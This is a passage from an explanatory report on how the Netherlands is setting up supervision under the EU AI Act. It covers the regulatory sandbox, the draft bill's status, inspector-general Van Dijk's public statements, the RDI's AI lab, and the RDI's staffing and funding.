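Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) contains written questions about the plan from five parties to the government. Nearly all the parties were uneasy about the number of authorities. The conservative-liberal VVD thought the government had described its decision to spread supervision without giving reasons for it. The Christian democratic CDA asked how companies and citizens would know which authority to approach.

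The social-liberal party D66 asked what instruments the AP and the RDI would have to keep interpretation uniform, and whether they could draw up joint guidelines. The right-wing party JA21 asked how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination, and who would decide when authorities' responsibilities overlapped. The draft requires cooperation protocols, which would allow joint guidelines, but it contains no procedure for disputes that the authorities cannot settle themselves.

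The government had only "largely" adopted the advice, so the left-wing PRO asked where it had departed from it and whether the supervisors could accept the result. PRO also asked who could already intervene against banned practices such as the untargeted scraping of facial images.

The document contains no replies from the government, and there is no firm evidence of how it answered. The draft settles some of the questions, but the parties were right that the plan contained little on who decides in a dispute or why ten authorities are better than fewer.

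### The regulatory sandbox

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or together with other states. A developer agrees a plan with the competent authority and can then build, train and test its system under supervision for a limited time before selling it. The authority explains what the Act requires and helps to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a serious risk appears and the developer cannot reduce it, the authority can stop the project. This partly answers JA21's question about how the government would guard against harm from experiments.

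At the end of the project, the developer gets a report on its activities and results and, on request, written proof of the activities it completed successfully. It can use these documents to show that its system complies, and supervisors and testing bodies must take them into account in its favour, although they do not amount to approval. The developer remains liable for damage, but it gets no fines under the AI Act for breaches during the project if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection may matter more than the report to a small company that cannot afford much legal advice.

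In May 2024 the AP and the RDI recommended that they coordinate the Dutch sandbox together. The authority competent for a particular system would lead the project and invite other authorities whose rules also applied. The government kept the idea of one sandbox for all sectors and called it the NL Sandbox. In the ministry's letter, Aerdts described the sandbox as legal and technical advice. The supervisors would not provide computing facilities or data and could not suspend any rules.

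The VVD asked where a physical sandbox would be and whether the whole country could become one. The sandbox would have no physical site, and declaring the whole country a sandbox would not exempt anyone from the Act, because developers in a sandbox still have to comply with it.

Under the draft, all the market surveillance authorities would set up the sandbox together, and each would handle the systems it would later supervise. A start-up that wanted help with an AI system that prevents dangerous pressure in a district heating network would probably deal with the RDI. If the start-up needed to reuse personal data from households under the AI Act's special provision for projects in the public interest, the AP would first advise the RDI on whether the conditions were met.

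Some systems would have more than one competent authority. For example, the transformer software could fall under the RDI for its use in the grid and under the ILT for its use at the water company. Either could then admit the developer after informing the other. The draft is looser than the advice, because it doesn't appoint a leader for such a project or require the admitting authority to invite the other. The minister could still add rules on procedure and choose one authority to receive applications. The RDI would be an obvious candidate because it is the single point of contact.

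Each authority could also limit the number of projects it takes on and would have to refuse applications beyond that limit. D66 had asked how start-ups and research institutes with little legal expertise would get into the sandbox. The Act makes participation free for small companies, apart from exceptional costs, but this doesn't help those refused because all the places are taken. The draft also leaves the selection criteria to the minister.

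The 2024 Act required the sandbox to be running by 2 August 2026. Like the Act's other dates, this deadline has to be read together with the amending regulation, Europees Parlement en de Raad's *Digitale omnibus inzake AI* (2026), which reached its final text on 18 June. The April plan gave no opening date for the NL Sandbox, and the VVD asked whether the government would meet the August deadline. The supervisors can prepare and give informal advice in the meantime, but the legal basis for the Dutch sandbox is in the draft act.

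### Where the bill stands

The bill's last confirmed stage is the consultation and the feasibility tests that ran alongside it. The AFM submitted its test on 11 June 2026. According to a note by officials at the Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering, the bill was to go to the cabinet around the summer and then to the Council of State, which advises on all government bills. The government must then revise the bill and find funding for it before the lower house can begin considering it, and the Senate must also approve it. There is no firm evidence that the bill has reached the Council of State or parliament. The article on its entry into force is also marked "PM".

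Until the Dutch act is in force, the RDI cannot use the AI Act to demand documents, order a correction or impose a fine, and it cannot approve testing bodies for biometric systems. It can still use its powers under other laws, for example to check algorithms that affect the stability and safety of telecom networks. It can also prepare for its new work. The RDI's *Eindadvies Inrichting AI toezicht Nederland* (2024) urged all the supervisors to do so while the law was being written, because the AI Act's deadlines were already running.

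Companies have to comply with the AI Act even while the Dutch act is not in force. Monterie (2026) reported in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* that the Commission began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, when new transparency requirements also took effect. The Commission's powers cover general-purpose models, so they do not make up for the missing Dutch supervisors. For now, the delay hampers supervision in the AP's future field more than in the RDI's, because the bans and transparency duties already apply, while the high-risk rules for a system like the one in the electricity network start only in December 2027. If the Dutch act is still not in force by then, the RDI will be unable to enforce those rules either.

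## Van Dijk's public statements on AI supervision and its capacity

Until the Dutch act is in force, Van Dijk can mostly only prepare the RDI for the AI Act and tell companies what to expect. Her own words on the subject are scarce and come mainly from one long interview in 2023 and a quotation in each of two press releases from 2024. Most of the other statements under her name are forewords to the RDI's plans and annual reports, and she may not have written these herself.

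### The 2023 interview

Van Dijk spoke to Computable in autumn 2023, shortly before a general election. She called the RDI a *maatschappelijk regisseur*, roughly an organiser on society's behalf, and herself the "oil man" who keeps the supervisors working together smoothly. Agentschap Telecom had concentrated on compliance and enforcement, but she said the RDI preferred to visit companies early, find out what was coming and explain what the rules would require.

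Van Dijk announced an AI lab modelled on the one where the RDI tests internet-connected devices. In the existing lab, the RDI runs pilots with manufacturers and checks whether new products would meet rules that do not apply yet. She admitted that not every company liked having the inspectorate so close at first. In the AI lab, the RDI, companies and other supervisors would examine how algorithms work and how to build safety into them.

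When the interviewer asked what she would advise politicians, Van Dijk called for a debate on the advantages and disadvantages of AI, including safety requirements, the labour market, which models to use and how to keep the country from missing out. She also wanted money for research into these questions, for example through the new lab.

She mentioned the "hype" around large language models such as ChatGPT as an example of how fast AI was developing. This is the closest she comes to discussing the most capable general-purpose models. There is no firm evidence that she has spoken about their particular dangers or how to supervise them. Supervising them is the AI Office's job.

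Computable also announced a keynote by her at Cybersec Netherlands, a security trade fair, in November 2023. ONE Conference lists a session with her titled "We need better regulatory tools for cyber resilience". There is no firm evidence of what she said about AI at either event.

### Two quotations and a hearing in 2024

The AP and the RDI issued joint press releases with their advice, but not every statement in them can be attributed to both leaders. In the first, the RDI's *Supervision of AI systems requires collaboration and must be arranged quickly* (June 2024), Van Dijk said that supervision that takes account of innovation requires supervisors to work with the developers and users of high-risk AI. Companies could explore with the RDI whether the rules applied to them and how to comply. She called regulatory sandboxes "a kind of breeding ground for responsible AI applications".

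The AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, argued for bringing specialist knowledge together in one authority. The two organisations jointly demanded enough money and staff, but the demand appears in neither quotation.

The trade publication Security Management reproduced the second release, from November 2024. In it, Van Dijk said that the wide participation in the advice underlined a shared commitment to bringing AI into Dutch society responsibly and safely. She added that supervisors also had to think about what a safe and innovative AI landscape would require in the future. Wolfsen, not Van Dijk, spoke of fairness and fundamental rights. This difference fits the division of work in the advice, but it means that neither quotation shows much about how she sees AI's harm to individuals.

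Between the two releases, on 10 October 2024, the lower house's committee on digital affairs held a one-hour round table on AI standards and supervision. According to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Akkoord gevraagd op deelname van Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur aan rondetafelgesprek Tweede Kamer* (2024), Van Dijk would represent the RDI. The committee had also invited the AP, the Institute for Human Rights, the standards institute NEN and the employers' organisations. The document is a request for the minister's consent, so the inspector-general's appearance went through the ministry.

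There is no firm evidence of what she said at the hearing. The RDI's *Position Paper rondetafelgesprek over toezicht en normuitleg AI* gives the inspectorate's position, which she presumably defended. In it, the RDI asked parliament for a quick appointment of the supervisors and a firm legal basis for cooperation. The joint letters contain the same requests but less about standards.

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. European standards bodies work out what a company has to do to meet them, and Dutch organisations take part through NEN. The RDI was already taking part in this work and wanted the coordinating supervisors to join. A supervisor that helps draft a standard can explain it to companies sooner. The RDI proposed the sandbox for questions that a standard leaves open in a particular case.

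The paper also differs in emphasis from the joint advice. It urged parliament to put the sector supervisor first, because that supervisor knows the field well enough to weigh the risks, and gave the financial supervisors, medical devices and traffic management systems as examples. It did not mention that the AP would supervise most of Annex III under the joint advice, which the two organisations were about to complete. A member of parliament who read only this paper could have expected a more decentralised system than the one the AP and the RDI proposed a month later.

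### AI in her forewords

In her foreword to *Netwerksamenwerking voor een betrouwbare digitale infrastructuur*, the RDI's annual plan published in February 2024, Van Dijk listed AI second among the year's five themes, after cooperation between supervisors and before digital resilience. She argued that supervision sector by sector was no longer enough. The plan's chapter on AI used the term "unknown unknowns" because nobody could yet tell which opportunities and threats the technology would bring.

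By October 2024 her emphasis had moved. The foreword to *Verantwoord verweven?*, the RDI's plan for 2025–2029, mentions AI once, alongside quantum technology, as an example of fast innovation. Most of the foreword is about cooperation and society's dependence on digital infrastructure, which cyberattacks or human error can disrupt.

In her foreword to the RDI's April 2025 annual report, *Een veranderende digitale wereld vraagt om samenwerking*, Van Dijk named the uncontrolled use of AI as one of three large risks of digitalisation, alongside uncontrolled imports of digital products and supply chains for which nobody had clear responsibility. She also defended the joint advice on the AI Act and its aim of sparing companies the law's complexity.

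The RDI reused the title *Verantwoord verweven?* for its 2026–2030 plan, published in October 2025. In the foreword, Van Dijk described AI as an almost inexhaustible source of knowledge and listed the safety risks of AI systems among the country's vulnerabilities. She gave more space to military threats, foreign cloud storage and dependence on suppliers outside the EU. She also acknowledged that legislation was running behind and that part of the RDI's supervision was therefore still in preparation.

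Her foreword to the RDI's annual report on 2025, *Toekomstgericht toezicht in een wereld onder spanning*, does not mention AI. It opens with geopolitical tension and gives digital resilience and sovereignty as guiding themes for the years ahead.

Van Dijk's forewords therefore place less emphasis on AI than they once did, and more on resilience and dependence on foreign suppliers. The decline is not steady, since she wrote more about AI in 2025 than in October 2024. It is also weak evidence about the RDI's work, because the same annual report has one section on AI supervision and another on the AI lab.

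The risks she mentions most often are unreliable products and failing infrastructure. She does not mention discrimination or other harm to fundamental rights in these five forewords. This is understandable for an inspectorate that would mainly supervise radio equipment and energy networks, but the RDI would also coordinate supervision of the whole Act with the AP, including the parts written to protect those rights.

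### The AI lab

Computable (2024) reported in February 2024 that the lab Van Dijk had announced in 2023 would start later that year. In October, the RDI told parliament that the lab, called the "AI-Safety&Security-lab", was operational. There is no firm evidence of its exact opening date.

The lab's first reported research concerned chatbots that leak data. The RDI concluded that ChatGPT in its standard set-up was vulnerable. The lab also drew up guidance with the national cybersecurity centre (NCSC) for organisations that build systems on general-purpose models. Van Dijk herself has said little about these models.

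Since 2025 the lab has had three lines of work, according to the RDI:

- The "observatory" follows new AI capabilities and the risks they bring.
- The forensic work supports inspections with technical evidence that will stand up legally.
- The "dialogue" line takes part in public debate and brings together the organisations involved.

The lab's reported results for 2025 are mostly in the first and third lines. It supported the sandbox pilot, ran workshops for European supervisors and helped to organise conferences. There is no firm evidence that it has published an examination of a company's algorithm, or that its findings have led to a penalty. That part of Van Dijk's plan may be under way out of public view.

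Training is part of the same preparation. When the RDI, UNESCO and the Commission launched their project on AI supervision in October 2023, the employers' director Focco Vijselaar spoke about the importance of supervision for business (Vijselaar, 2023, *Het belang van toezicht op AI voor de industrie*). By the end of 2025, UNESCO had trained about 700 supervisors from more than 15 EU member states. They learned to assess an AI system together with the setting where people use it and the other laws that apply there.

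In 2025 the AP and the RDI also formalised their joint coordination as the AI Coordination Centre and agreed how to direct it.

### Early guidance and enforcement

Early contact, which Van Dijk prefers, lets a developer change a design before selling the product. This is cheaper than a recall, which may also come too late for the people affected. Early contact also lets inspectors learn about new technology from the companies that make it. Because the European standards for high-risk AI are late, a small company may have nobody but the regulator to ask what a requirement means.

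The approach is risky if the inspectorate becomes too close to the companies it supervises. A developer that followed the RDI's advice would have good reason to object if the RDI later found fault with the result. Inspectors who depend on a company's openness may also hesitate to fine it. This is a familiar problem for regulators, though there is no firm evidence that any critic has raised it about the RDI's AI work in particular.

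Van Dijk told Computable that the RDI did impose measures but preferred not to publicise them, because it did not want to harm companies unnecessarily. This protects a company that corrects an honest mistake. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the RDI is strict enough, or equally strict with everyone, and other companies cannot learn from the case.

The RDI's record under other laws is reassuring. In 2024 it fined the telecom companies Odido and VodafoneZiggo for using customers' traffic data for purposes the law did not allow, and published the results of its investigation. It also made SpaceX stop offering satellite internet in the Caribbean Netherlands without the required concession. In its plan for 2026–2030, the RDI promised to be more open about its decisions. Its motto for supervising product accessibility, "soft where possible, hard where needed", would also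 suit AI, but the RDI has not yet been able to take the hard approach under the AI Act.

### Staff and money

The RDI has grown quickly. The figures up to 2024 come from its annual report and the later ones from its plans.

| Year | Full-time posts | Turnover, € million | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 344.5 | 53.6 | Actual |
| 2022 | 391.1 | 67.2 | Actual |
| 2023 | 424.3 | 79.3 | Actual |
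| 2024 | 482.4 | 90.5 | Actual |
| 2025 | 497 | 97.4 | Planned in October 2024 |
| 2026 | 530 | 111.8 | Planned in October 2025 |
| 2030 | 509 | None given | Planned in October 2025 |

The number of posts rose by 40% between 2020 and 2024, but little of the growth can be linked to AI. The RDI attributed the increase it expected by 2029 to new laws on cybersecurity and the resilience of essential organisations, which bring thousands of organisations under its supervision. The budgets for 2025 and 2026 have no separate line for AI, and there is no firm evidence of how many people work on it or what the lab costs.

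Under the October 2025 plan, the RDI would shrink by 21 posts between 2026 and 2030. The AI Act's high-risk rules and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets EU security rules for digital products, both start to apply in that period. The plan does not explain the decrease, but the most likely reason is that it counts only money already promised. The RDI's newer plan for 2027–2031, which 1848.nl lists under 26 October 2026, may have changed these numbers.

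Much of the difficulty comes from how the RDI is funded. Ministries pay it for the work they commission, and licence holders pay fees. Of the €111.8 million planned for 2026, the economics ministry was to provide about €58 million, and licence holders and other ministries €27 million each. A new task therefore needs a ministry willing to pay for it.

For AI, this applies to each supervisor separately. If one ministry paid and another did not, the RDI could have its specialists ready while the inspectorate it was supposed to help had nobody to work with them. In its position paper, the RDI suggested that central, government-wide funding might suit AI better, and pointed out that parliament, which controls the budget, could have a role. There is no firm evidence that the government has adopted the idea.

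A year later, the RDI put its own condition more firmly in its plan for 2026–2030, which made sufficient structural funding a precondition for taking on supervision of the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. As part of a ministry, the RDI probably could not refuse a task given to its own minister. If the money fell short, it would more likely carry out fewer inspections and give less help to other supervisors.

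The feasibility tests on the draft bill should show what each supervisor needs. The RDI reported advising the ministry in 2025 on whether the planned supervision would be workable and effective, but there is no firm evidence of a published RDI feasibility test or of a funding amount for its AI tasks. Funding for the whole bill was still unsettled at the bill's last confirmed stage.
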